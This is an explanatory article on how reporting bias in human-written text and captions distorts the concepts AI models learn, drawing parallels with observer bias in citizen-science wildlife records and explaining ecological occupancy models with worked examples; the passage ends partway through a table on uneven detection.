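# How the habits of the people who produce data distort the concepts a model learns

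## What does it mean for people's habits to distort a concept?

Concept distortion is a lasting gap between the concept a machine-learning model has learned and what that concept should track, caused by the way people produced the training data. Models that handle language and images learn mostly from material people made for each other, such as web pages, news stories, captioned photographs and ratings. Few of these people meant to provide a balanced sample of the world. They photographed what interested them and mentioned what seemed worth mentioning, and a model trained on the results picks up those choices too. Ecologists face a similar problem, because volunteers now supply a large part of the world's wildlife records, and they also go where they like and record what they like.

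### Mentions and events

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme questioned an assumption behind programs that extract general knowledge from text, that the more often people write something, the truer or more typical it is. They used a Google dataset of short word sequences from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. "Was late" occurred 368,922 times and "was on time" occurred 23,997 times. Phrases such as "her eyes" occurred 18,455,030 times and phrases such as "his spleen" 47,216 times, a ratio of about 390 to 1, although nearly everybody has both organs. They called this reporting bias, the gap between how often something is true or happens and how often people mention it.

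For travel accidents, official statistics supply the true side of the comparison. Gordon and Van Durme set United States figures for 2006 beside the number of times "car crash", "motorcycle accident" and similar phrases appeared in the web text:

| Vehicle | Mentions | Crashes | Miles travelled | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.75 million | 4.34 million | 1,683 billion | 388,000 |
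| Motorcycle | 269,000 | 101,000 | 12.4 billion | 122,000 |
| Airplane | 604,000 | 83 | 6.6 billion | 79.7 million |

Per mile, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as airplanes, yet plane crashes drew more than twice as many mentions. Dividing crashes by miles travelled is a kind of effort correction, similar to an ecologist dividing sightings by hours of watching. Cars had 43 times as many crashes as motorcycles, but Americans drove them 136 times as far, so motorcycles were riskier per mile. Miles measure the opportunities for a crash to happen, though, whereas the ecologist's hours measure the opportunities for somebody to see and record an animal. The mention counts have no equivalent of the ecologist's hours, and one would be hard to find because nobody logged how much people wrote about each kind of vehicle.

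Software can skew the data further. Gordon and Van Durme also counted the claims that Knext, a program that turns sentences into general statements about the world, had extracted from books, news and blogs. This count reversed the order of murder and breathing, with 16,890 claims about murder and 41,215 about breathing, partly because Knext discards a claim about murder if the sentence names no victim.

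The murder example has a recent counterpart. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage by the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of those deaths but 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. The three outlets differ in politics but were skewed in nearly the same way, so a reader would not have noticed the skew by comparing them.

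### Why people mention some things and leave out others

Much of the explanation goes back to Paul Grice, a philosopher who described conversation as a cooperative activity with tacit rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes the two halves of one such rule, the maxim of quantity. Speakers should say as much as the exchange requires, and they should say no more. The second half explains why spleens go unmentioned. Listeners already know that people have two legs and that pencils tend to be yellow, so speakers leave those facts out, but they do mention that a man has one leg or that a pencil is blue.

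Gordon and Van Durme turned this into a set of hypotheses. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. People also leave out trivial things, even unusual ones. A scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy, but it seldom matters enough to report. Some knowledge is hardly ever written down, such as the fact that nobody can grab something out of reach.

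People also over-mention what they value and what surprises them. Reports of a forest fire list the homes destroyed and the people killed, but not the chipmunks. "Won the race" is six times as common as "lost the race", though most races have at least as many losers as winners. Red hair gets 382,989 mentions to brown hair's 594,997, far more than its share of the population. What gets over-reported also varies by genre, as between a sports page and a financial newspaper.

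These tendencies don't follow a single rule, such as "rare things get too much attention", that one could simply invert. People leave out the scratch even though it is rare, and they mention brown hair when describing a stranger even though it is common. Text also conveys obvious facts indirectly. For example, "both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and Gordon and Van Durme proposed mining such presuppositions for the knowledge that nobody states outright.

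Image captions show the same pattern. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that people usually write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat to the left of a dog", because mentioning the position would seem to give one animal undue importance. Counting six cats takes effort and tells most readers little more than "a group of cats". Captions also rarely mention what is absent from a picture. The researchers searched LAION, a collection of billions of web images with captions, for relevant keywords, then checked samples by hand to see how many captions expressed this kind of information. They estimate that 0.1% of captions express a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% a temporal relation such as before or after, and 1.7% a count. They connect these gaps with models' poor performance on the corresponding tasks.

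### The habits of wildlife recorders

iNaturalist is a platform where anybody can upload a photograph or sound recording of a wild organism, with no rules about where to go or what to record. Geurts, Reynolds and Starzomski (2023), in *Turning observations into biodiversity data*, mapped about 1.6 million land records from British Columbia. They found 94% of them within 1 km of a road and 75% within 160 m. The average record lay 309 m from a road; the average random point in the province lay 5,277 m away. In Hungary, Szabolcs, Wenner and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution and Sampling Biases of Citizen Science Observations Uploaded to iNaturalist*, found more records close to urban areas, and peaks at midday, in early summer and at weekends. The weekend peak, at least, can hardly be the wildlife's doing.

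Recorders also favour some organisms over others. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility, the largest store of such data, held 3.13 billion records by July 2025. *Understanding the adequacy and representativeness of species distribution data*, by Hughes, Demirel and colleagues, puts the share of birds at 64.3%.

In *Large-bodied birds are over-represented in unstructured citizen science data*, Callaghan, Poore and colleagues (2021) compared iNaturalist with eBird, where birdwatchers submit checklists and state whether they have listed every species they identified. Across 507 species in the United States, large birds and birds that gather in flocks appeared in iNaturalist more often than the eBird totals would predict. They think this is probably because iNaturalist contributors have to notice a bird and then usually photograph it, which is easier with a large one, while many eBird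 users identify birds by ear. They found no effect of bright colour, but eBird is not an exact record of the birds present either, so the comparison would not show a preference for colourful birds if users of both platforms shared it.

Record counts alone don't show why people record what they do, so Arazy, Kaplan-Mintz and colleagues (2024), in *A local community on a global collective intelligence platform*, spent four years with a group of iNaturalist volunteers in northern Israel. The volunteers weighed four kinds of considerations: how easily they could record a thing, what the community valued, personal taste, and convenience. Some individual preferences cancelled out across the group, but those that most members shared remained in the pooled data, much as the three news outlets' shared preference for homicide stories did.

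### A vocabulary for the problem

A concept here is what a model uses to group cases and predict their other properties. A model that treats eyes as nearly certain in a person but spleens as rare has a distorted concept of a person. More data of the same kind won't correct the distortion. Whether a concept is distorted depends on its purpose. Gordon and Van Durme note that a program for parsing sentences needs information about how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", so the frequencies in text are the right ones for that purpose, regardless of how often real cats meow.

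Ecologists split the making of a record into two parts. The *state process* is what is true in the world, whether or not anyone records it. The *observation process* is everything that decides whether people notice a truth, record it and pass it into a dataset, including filters like Knext's. Within the observation process, *effort* is how much looking, writing or collecting people did in a given place, time or subject. *Detection probability* is the chance that one look, or one description, records something that is there. With text and captions, this mostly depends on whether writers mention what they can already see, such as that there are six cats in a picture.

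Kamath and colleagues compared descriptions of the same photographs written under different instructions. Some instructions produced two to three times as many counts and spatial relations as others. This is a clear case of the observation process (what people write down) changing while the state process (what the photographs show) stays the same.

Three kinds of distortion follow from these habits.

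*Uneven coverage* results from who looks where. The British Columbia roadside example shows this, as does Wikipedia. Arazy and colleagues note that Wikipedia covers Western history and geography much more fully than it covers other cultures. Size alone does not fix this. In *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, Trott argues that every training corpus samples particular dialects, settings and periods, and that a larger one need not be more representative.

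*Silence* concerns things people can plainly see but don't mention, such as the spleen, the number of cats or a journey that ended on time.

*False association* occurs when a model ties a concept to a cue that just happens to occur with it in the records. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story told by Douglas Lenat about Cyc, his hand-built database of common knowledge. Cyc once inferred that everybody born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from earlier times in the database were famous. The entries may all have been correct, but obscure people from those times had almost no chance of being included. Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the concept. Uneven coverage can also produce spurious features. For example, a naive model of the British Columbia records would infer that almost all living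 things prefer to live beside a road.

### How different worlds leave the same records

The distortions share a common form:

recorded rate = true rate × effort × chance of mention

The true rates for eyes and spleens are nearly equal, so the ratio of 390 to 1 must come almost entirely from the other two factors. We can infer this because we know the true ratio independently, from anatomy. Without such a source, we can learn only the product of the three factors from the records. The same product describes false association when the factors depend on combinations of traits, as when the chance of an entry is high for a famous Victorian and close to zero for an obscure one.

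A blank on the map is hard to interpret because a product is zero if any of its factors is zero. Mair and Ruete (2016) list the possible explanations in *Explaining Spatial Variation in the Recording Effort of Citizen Science Data*: the species was absent, no recorder was there, or a recorder was there and reported nothing.

The formula simplifies by assuming that every record is correct, although *Citizen science data as a tool for monitoring moss diversity in Poland* describes a familiar moss whose count is high in large part because people and software mistake similar-looking species for it. The formula also assumes that its factors are independent, but a place known to be rich in species may attract more recorders for that reason.

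Arazy and colleagues give the example of wolves. Reports of wolves go up from one year to the next, either because there are more wolves or because attacks on livestock have made people more interested in them. We can't tell which from the reports alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in the first year walkers spend 5,000 hours in the area, have a wolf in view during 1% of those hours, and report one sighting in five. That gives 10 records. The next year there are 20.

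| | Share of hours with a wolf in view | Hours walked | Chance of a report | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1% | 5,000 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Second year, more wolves | 2% | 5,000 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Second year, more interest | 1% | 5,000 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Second year, more walkers | 1% | 10,000 | 0.2 | 20 |

Ten times as many walkers in both years would turn 10 and 20 into 100 and 200 in every version, so the counts still wouldn't show which version is true. In statistical terms, the true rate is not *identifiable* from these records, which means that the data and assumptions are consistent with more than one value, however much data there is. A log of the hours walked would reveal the extra walkers, but it wouldn't distinguish more wolves from more interest, because the reports contain no information about how many sightings people kept to themselves.

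## How far do these habits distort what models learn?

A model trained on skewed records may learn concepts that are less skewed than the records, since it can infer unstated facts from sentences that assume them. It may also exaggerate the skew. Since 2020, researchers have checked models against facts about the world, first with text alone and later with captioned images.

### Murders, taps and bananas

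Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, used three language models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, to repeat some of Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons. They estimated from US statistics how often people breathe, eat, die and so on over a lifetime. They had the models complete phrases such as "The person is" and compared the scores of the verbs with these estimates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero when distributions are identical, was 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. Plain word counts from the web came closer, at 2.94.

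The models gave good estimates for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating. They did worse on breathing and thinking, and they rated dying as even more frequent than the word counts suggest. Shwartz and Choi think BERT may have got this from Wikipedia, which has many entries on dead people. That would make the mistake much like Cyc's about famous Victorians. RoBERTa, which learned from the web, overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested. However, the word counts came from different text than the models' training data, so the models may have exaggerated less than the comparison suggests.

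The models also produced sensational events when predicting what happens next. After "The man turned on the faucet", the largest GPT-2 produced running water, water gushing out of the sink or the man's blood spraying everywhere, depending on how the researchers picked words from its predictions. Gordon and Van Durme had suggested learning ordinary outcomes from sentences about surprises, since "she crashed her car but wasn't hurt" implies that crashes usually hurt people. Shwartz and Choi added sentences of this form to a multiple-choice test of causes and effects, and accuracy usually fell. The models associated onions with watering eyes, but the word "not" had little effect on their predictions.

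Colour is a convenient test because everyone knows the colour of a banana but few people state it. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) collected people's judgments of the colours of 521 common objects. Models trained only on text followed word counts more closely than they followed these judgments. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, matched the judgments better.

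*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) then tested much larger text models on the same objects. Picking the colour that most often precedes an object's name in books gives the right answer for 36.3% of objects, and RoBERTa was right for 37.6%. The largest GPT-3 reached 63.1% and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM reached 64.9%, after seeing five worked examples. For objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, both exceeded 80%, compared with 43.9% for the method based on word counts in books.

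So larger models showed less of at least one kind of reporting bias, even without seeing any images. Liu and colleagues are cautious about explaining why. They counted only colour words right beside the object's name, and a longer passage may well include the fact that most bananas are yellow. Larger models may simply be better at using such passages.

### Four things captions leave out

Kamath and colleagues looked at information that is much rarer in captions than colour: positions, counts, negations, and what comes before or after. "Black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION's captions, more than all four of these kinds put together. Besides LAION, they searched COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions by crowdworkers, and the training text of LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, two open models that answer questions about images. These are their estimates of the percentage of texts that really express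 each kind of information:

| Source of text | Position | Count | Negation | Before/after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The figures are rough because each depends on a sample of only 100 texts. To find descriptions of position, the researchers searched only for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", so a caption with "behind" or "next to" didn't count.

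Having a model write the captions doesn't avoid the problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA's training text and was told to mention counts and positions. Number words appeared in 12.4% of LLaVA's texts, but only about half of these were actual counts of things in the picture. Many of the rest were mistakes, and GPT-4 also wrote "left of" for things on the right. A model that counts badly because of its own training data can therefore pass the weakness on to the next model.

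The researchers then tested models on all four kinds of information. For positions, a model had to choose among four captions for a photograph of two household objects. For counts, it had to choose or state a number from 2 to 10. The negation test offered four captions of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red", only one of them true. For time, the model had to decide whether a picture showed the moment before or after an event. The results below are percentages correct:

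| | Position | Count | Negation | Before/after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 412 | 507 | 800 | 200 |
| Guessing | 25 | 11.1 | 25 | 50 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0 | 87.8 | 49.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
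| People (estimate) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, did worse than guessing on negation. It did not account for the word "not", so it gave higher scores to captions that named something visible. Three of the four captions did this, and all three were wrong. Its counting score looks better, but the counting images came from LAION, so OpenCLIP may have been trained on them.

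The last four models in the table are commercial ones from 2024. They come close to human accuracy on positions, but o1 got about a third of the negation questions wrong and GPT-4o did slightly worse than guessing. Their makers don't disclose the training data, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the success came from scale and how much from data collected on purpose.

### Does more of the same data help?

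Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion captioned images. In ordinary object recognition, errors fall steeply as models and datasets grow. Errors on spatial positions and the order of events did not fall at all, and the error rate on negation stayed around 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

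They also tested a model whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages. It did worse on everything except negation, and they conclude from this that speakers of all languages leave these things out. That would explain why the model didn't improve, but not why its counting score fell by almost half, from 43.4% to 23.3%, so something else must have changed as well.

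These curves are good evidence about models like CLIP, which learn by picking the right caption for an image out of a batch. The words "cat" and "dog" are usually enough to identify the caption, so the model can ignore "left of" even when the caption includes it. Training on more examples of the same task doesn't remove that shortcut. There is less evidence about models that generate text. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised LLaVA-1.5's score on positions from 37.6% to 61.7%, but its negation score fell and its other two scores barely changed. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the trends might not hold at much larger scales.

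Their result also has to be consistent with the banana example, where scale clearly did help. They point out that colour words combine in a regular way. Black shoes and black horses share a visible property, so a model can learn "black" from the things people do call black and apply it to the rest. By contrast, a picture taken before a game has little in common with one taken before an exam. More generally, a larger model can recover an unstated fact if the records depend on it in some indirect way. If they don't, adding more records doesn't help, just as reports from ten times as many walkers would not have explained why wolf reports rose.

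### Asking for what people leave out

If people leave counts and negations out of captions from habit, they should include them when asked. Kamath and colleagues had crowdworkers caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three were the sets used for COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo (the captions behind Molmo), and the fourth was a new set that asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many captions out of 100 contained each kind.

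| Kind of information | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Count | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before/after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

COCO's instructions told workers not to describe what might have happened earlier or later, so the rise from 2 to 44 starts from an artificially low point. But the LLaVA and PixMo instructions, which ask for counts and positions, led to few mentions of time either. People mostly described only what the instructions asked for. Even when workers had to write at least 50 words instead of 8, none of the 50 captions used negation or mentioned time, though mentions of positions and counts roughly doubled.

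How much a model gains from such captions is harder to tell, because the researchers couldn't afford to collect a large training set this way. Instead, they further trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share their own instructions had produced. The extra counting examples came from TallyQA, a set of counting questions, rather than from captions. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary LLaVA data. The 3.7-point difference is about 19 of the 507 test images. This gain is small, but changing the main training data would probably have a larger effect than a brief round of extra training.

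Negation is also difficult because the list of things absent from a picture is endless. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, note that a missing basketball is usually too trivial to mention. They limited their 12,118 images to absences that matter for safety, such as a grinder without a guard or a workshop without a fire extinguisher, and found that current models have difficulty describing them. Somebody has to decide which absences are worth recording, so asking for negations replaces the caption writer's sense of relevance with that of whoever wrote the instructions.

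### Counting, negation and space in 2026

By 2026, models had become good at simple counting. In *HoloCount*, Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026) tested more than 20 models on 2,480 counting questions of 20 kinds. The best open model, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, answered 76.9% of all the questions correctly, and 92.9% of the simplest ones, such as "how many apples are there?" Dense scenes remained hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact count for 49% of them, and most open models for less than 10%.

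Two parts of HoloCount are relevant to expectations formed from text. One uses images that contradict common knowledge, such as a lobster with one claw or a cat with three legs. The other uses questions about things that aren't in the picture, so the right answer is zero. Between the versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 122 billion parameters, scores rose from 80.8% to 90.7% on simple counting and from 87.6% to 90.8% on the zero questions, but only from 44.2% to 47.9% on the contradictory images. Scale improved counting but did little to make the model rely on the picture rather than on prior expectations.

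Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern. It scored highest on the contradictory images, at 73.6%, though it may have had an advantage because a Google image generator made them. It scored lowest on absent objects, at 55.2%, behind much smaller models. Deng and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards detailed description. The wording of the questions may also contribute, since people rarely ask how many of something there are unless there are some.

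Models can also improve without new data or a larger size. Letting Qwen3.5 reason step by step before answering raised its scores by 10.6 to 15.4 points at every size. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that general models told to locate each object first often match or beat specialised counting systems. In such cases the model could already recognise the objects but didn't routinely go through them one by one.

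*HoloCount*'s zero questions only partly test how models handle negation in language, because they don't contain the word "not". *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, NegVQA, on which models did worse with negated questions, especially smaller models. That is some evidence that scale helps with negation, contrary to the OpenCLIP curves.

Harder tests have replaced the spatial tests that the 2024 models nearly solved. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.0% and people scored 87.8%, with especially wide gaps on questions about perspective and the relations between objects. On the three tasks in *StateSight* (2026) that involve reconstructing a spatial arrangement, GPT-5.5 scored 59.3%, 33.3% and 28.3%, and people scored 80.8%, 68.8% and 64.3%. People also find these tasks hard, so missing prepositions in captions can hardly be the only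 reason for the models' low scores.

In *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied tasks for which words are inadequate, such as following one wire through a tangle or keeping track of which of many identical objects have already been counted. Their benchmark, BrickVision, requires a model to refer to things that no short phrase picks out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 15.5%, but GPT-6 Astra scored 68.7%. Given that jump, it would be unwise to call any of these gaps permanent, but we can't tell whether scale caused the improvement, because the training data are again unknown.

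Average scores can also hide a distortion, since people's habits shape the tests too. *CountVideoBench* (2026) examined nine video benchmarks and found that the median true count was five or less in each. The three most common counts made up between 45% and 93% of the videos, so a model could fail on every rarer number and still do well. Similarly, most of the counts in the captions Kamath and colleagues collected were "two", partly because few of the photographs showed more than two of anything.

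### Who counts as a person?

People also leave out whatever they take for granted about each other. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) gives the example of two captions from a collection of photographs, "a little girl in a pink dress" and "an Asian girl in a pink dress". The caption writer apparently took whiteness as the default and mentioned race only when the girl wasn't white.

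Such defaults can become part of the concept. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (2022), April Bailey, Adina Williams and Andrei Cimpian used word embeddings, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. In embeddings built from a very large body of web text, words for people in general, such as "person", were closer to words for men than to words for women. A program that relied on these embeddings would treat a man as a more typical person than a woman, although men are about half of humanity.

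Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez examined which attributes writers mention. In 20 billion words of online news, "black" came before 1.6% of occurrences of "woman" and "white" before 0.5%, although white Americans greatly outnumber black Americans and most of the sources were American. "Asian" was nearly three times as likely to come before "woman" as before "man".

They then took 28,500 sentences containing "a person", "a woman" or "a man", inserted words for race, sexuality, gender identity or disability, and measured how much less predictable each sentence became for a model. They tested the race words on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and the words for sexuality and gender identity on early versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma. Every insertion made the sentences less predictable, but the effect was generally smaller for women than for men. In the models' predictions, a woman's race or sexuality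 was more likely to be specified than a man's, just as news writers specified race more often for women. Sentence length can affect the measure, so the overall drop in predictability is hard to interpret. Length is less likely to explain the difference between women and men, since the same words were added to both sets of sentences.

The models did not rate every majority trait as unlikely to be mentioned. "White" and "black" were both among the most probable race words, and "cisgender" was about as probable as "transgender". The researchers suggest that public debate about race and trans rights has made both words in each pair familiar. Whether people leave a trait unmentioned therefore depends on public debate as well as on how common the trait is.

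### Repeating what people say and believing it

A model that predicts the phrase "Asian woman" more often than "Asian man" may be right about news writing. Its concept is distorted only if it also uses that prediction as a fact about the world, for instance by overestimating how many Asian people are women. "Believing" something here means using it as a fact wherever it matters, however the question is worded.

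Tests that have a model fill a blank or rate a sentence can't separate what the model expects people to write from what it has learned about the world. A perfect model of English prose would give "killed" a high score after "The person is", because reporters write it so often. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that their models' scores aren't estimates of frequency, though people often use such scores to measure plausibility. MARB, too, measures what a model expects writers to mention.

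The colour experiments come closer, because the prompt was about the world ("It is known that most bananas have the color…") and Liu and colleagues compared the answers with both people's judgments and word counts. The table shows how well PaLM's ranking of the colours agreed with each, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| PaLM's parameters | No examples: people | No examples: word counts | Five examples: people | Five examples: word counts |
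|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 34.7 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 62.0 |
| 62 billion | 33.5 | 64.4 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| 540 billion | 46.0 | 66.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 |

Without examples, even the largest model's answers matched the word counts better than they matched people's answers. Five worked examples reversed this. The examples can't have taught the model the colours of hundreds of other objects, so it must have learned many of them already and needed to be shown what kind of answer to give. The smallest model stayed closer to the word counts even with the examples, as one would expect if it had learned less about the objects themselves. Testing only without examples would have made the largest model look as distorted as the smallest.

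The form of the answer matters for images as well. A model that describes a photograph as "a group of cats" may be able to count them but leave out the number, as people often do. That can't explain OpenCLIP's errors on positions or negation, because OpenCLIP only had to choose between captions that already contained the information.

The three-legged cats are a more puzzling case. Models must have learned that cats normally have four legs even though people rarely mention it in captions. That generalization is correct, but many models misapply it to a particular cat and report four legs where there are three. Asking how many legs cats normally have would not reveal this error. Testing with photographs of ordinary cats would not reveal it either, because the expected and visible numbers would be the same.

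## How do ecologists tell absence from a failure to notice?

An ecologist who hears no toads at a marsh can't be sure that none live there. A model's count of a cat's legs can be checked against the photograph, but nobody has a definitive list of the marshes that hold toads. Ecologists usually deal with this by visiting the same marshes more than once. If observers often miss toads at marshes where they heard them on another night, they have probably also missed toads at some of the marshes where they never heard any, and they can use the rate of misses to estimate how many such marshes there are.

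### Detection histories

*Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) turned this reasoning into a statistical model, now called an occupancy model. Observers visit a set of sites several times in a season and write 1 if they detect the species and 0 if they don't. Five visits to a pond might give 01010, which is the pond's detection history. Each visit is a *replicate*, an independent look at the same unchanged site. The model estimates two probabilities from these histories. *Occupancy*, written ψ (psi), is the probability that a site holds the species. The detection probability, written p, is the probability that observers detect the species on a single visit to a site that holds it.

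Fitting the model means finding the values of ψ and p that give the observed histories the highest probability, or likelihood. A pond with the history 01010 must hold the species, because the model assumes that nobody records an animal that isn't there. Its likelihood is therefore the chance that the pond is occupied, multiplied by the chance of each visit's result:

ψ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄ × (1 − p₅)

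Here p₁ is the detection probability on the first visit, and so on. A pond with the history 00000 may hold a species that observers missed five times, or it may not hold the species at all, so its likelihood is a sum:

ψ × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅) + (1 − ψ)

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of the terms for all the ponds. If nobody visited a pond on one of the occasions, that pond's term omits that occasion.

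### A worked example

Suppose observers visit 100 ponds twice. They find the species on both visits at 10 ponds, on one visit at 20, and on neither at 70. Assume for now that p is the same everywhere.

The observers made 40 detections in all, two at each of the 10 ponds and one at each of the 20. Half of those detections came from ponds where the other visit succeeded too, so a visit to an occupied pond seems to succeed half the time:

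p = 2·10 / (2·10 + 20) = 0.5

An occupied pond then has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of escaping both visits. The 30 ponds with records are therefore only about 75% of the occupied ones:

ψ = 30 / (100 × 0.75) = 0.40

The species was recorded at 30 of the 100 ponds, and the model estimates that it occupies 10 more. The model doesn't identify which of the 70 ponds without a record these are, so it gives each a one in seven chance of being occupied. After five visits without a record, that chance would be only about 2%.

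The same reasoning can also show whether a species is rarer in one kind of place or just harder to notice there. Suppose observers also visit 100 swamps twice and find the species at only 15. If they found it twice at 5 swamps and once at 10, p is still 0.5 and ψ is 0.20, so the species is rarer in swamps. If they found it twice at 2 and once at 13, p is about 0.24 and ψ about 0.36, so the species is nearly as common in swamps as in ponds but harder to notice there. In the earlier example, the yearly totals of wolf reports couldn't be used to tell more wolves from more interest because they didn't include repeat visits to the same sites.

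Researchers handle such differences with covariates, which are measured conditions that may affect ψ or p. MacKenzie and colleagues used a logistic formula, exp(XB) / (1 + exp(XB)), where X is the set of conditions and B the weights the model estimates. The formula keeps every probability between 0 and 1. Because occupancy doesn't change during the season, its covariates must be fixed features of the site, such as whether it is a pond or a swamp. Detection can also depend on things that change between visits, such as the temperature that evening.

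The estimates rest on three main assumptions:

- *Closure.* A site's status stays the same throughout the season. If animals leave between visits, the model treats their absence as a failure to notice them, so p comes out too low and ψ too high for any one date.
- *Independence.* One visit's result doesn't influence another's, and neither do results at other sites. Suppose word got round about the sightings in the example, so that 10 of the 20 ponds with a single record gained a second. Then p would be 0.8 and ψ only 0.31, and the correction would almost vanish.
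- *No false detections.* Observers may miss the species but never record it where it is absent.

### Toads in Maryland

MacKenzie and colleagues tried the model on records from Frogwatch USA, whose volunteers listened for three minutes after sundown at wetlands around Washington and Baltimore in 2000. To satisfy the closure assumption, they used only the dates between the first and last time anyone heard the species.

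Volunteers visited 29 sites an average of 8.9 times each, though the number of visits ranged from 2 to 58. They heard American toads at 10 sites (34%), while the model estimated that toads occupied 49%, or about 14. The standard error was about 13 percentage points, nearly as large as the correction, so volunteers probably missed toads at some sites, but these data don't establish how many. Volunteers heard the spring peeper, a small tree frog, at 24 sites (83%), and the model's estimate was only slightly higher, at 85%.

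The volunteers also chose the sites, and they didn't choose at random. The model can allow for toads they failed to hear at these wetlands, but it has no data from wetlands that nobody visited. If people sign up to monitor ponds where they have already heard frogs, 0.49 is too high for the region as a whole, and more visits to the same ponds won't reveal this.

### How many visits does it take?

MacKenzie and colleagues also tested the model on simulated data for 20, 40 or 60 sites with known occupancy (ψ). Five visits gave reasonably unbiased estimates when the detection probability (p) was 0.3 or more, but with only two visits, p had to be about 0.5 to get similar results. When p was 0.1, the model often estimated ψ as close to 1, because empty sites were hard to distinguish from sites where observers had kept missing the species. The estimated standard errors were then very small, so the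 worst estimates could look the most precise. MacKenzie and colleagues advise distrusting an estimate of ψ close to 1 if p is below 0.15 and there were fewer than seven visits.

A later paper by MacKenzie and other occupancy modellers suggests planning enough visits to have an 85–95% chance of detecting the species at least once at an occupied site. That takes three or four visits if p is 0.5, roughly five to eight if it is 0.3, and 18 to 28 if it is 0.1. Low values are common. *Accounting for Imperfect Detection in Ecology*, a review of published studies, took the lowest detection probability from each paper that had estimated any and found a median of 0.29. But researchers are more likely to estimate detection when they expect problems with it, so this figure may not be typical of all surveys.

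Ecologists can save travel by doing repeat surveys on one trip, with several observers working independently or one observer surveying the site twice in an evening. But two surveys on the same windy evening are likely to miss the same frogs, which makes the independence assumption less plausible. Ecologists can also save travel by revisiting only some of the sites and applying the detection probability from those to the rest.

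### When some sites are harder than others

The worked example assumed that p was the same at every occupied pond. Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating Abundance from Repeated Presence–Absence Data or Point Counts*, explain why it usually isn't. An observer needs to notice only one animal to record the species, so a site with many animals gives more chances. If an observer detects each animal with probability r, the detection probability at a site with N animals is

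p = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

With r = 0.1, a pond with one animal has a p of 0.10, and a pond with eight has a p of 0.57. Suppose 60 of the 100 ponds are occupied, half of them by one animal and half by eight. Two visits would then be expected to give the same counts as before. They would even be possible if the species lived at every pond:

| Occupancy (ψ) | Detection probability at occupied ponds | Found twice | Found once | Never found |
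|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 at all of them | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.60 | 0.57 at half, 0.10 at half | 10 | 20 | 70 |
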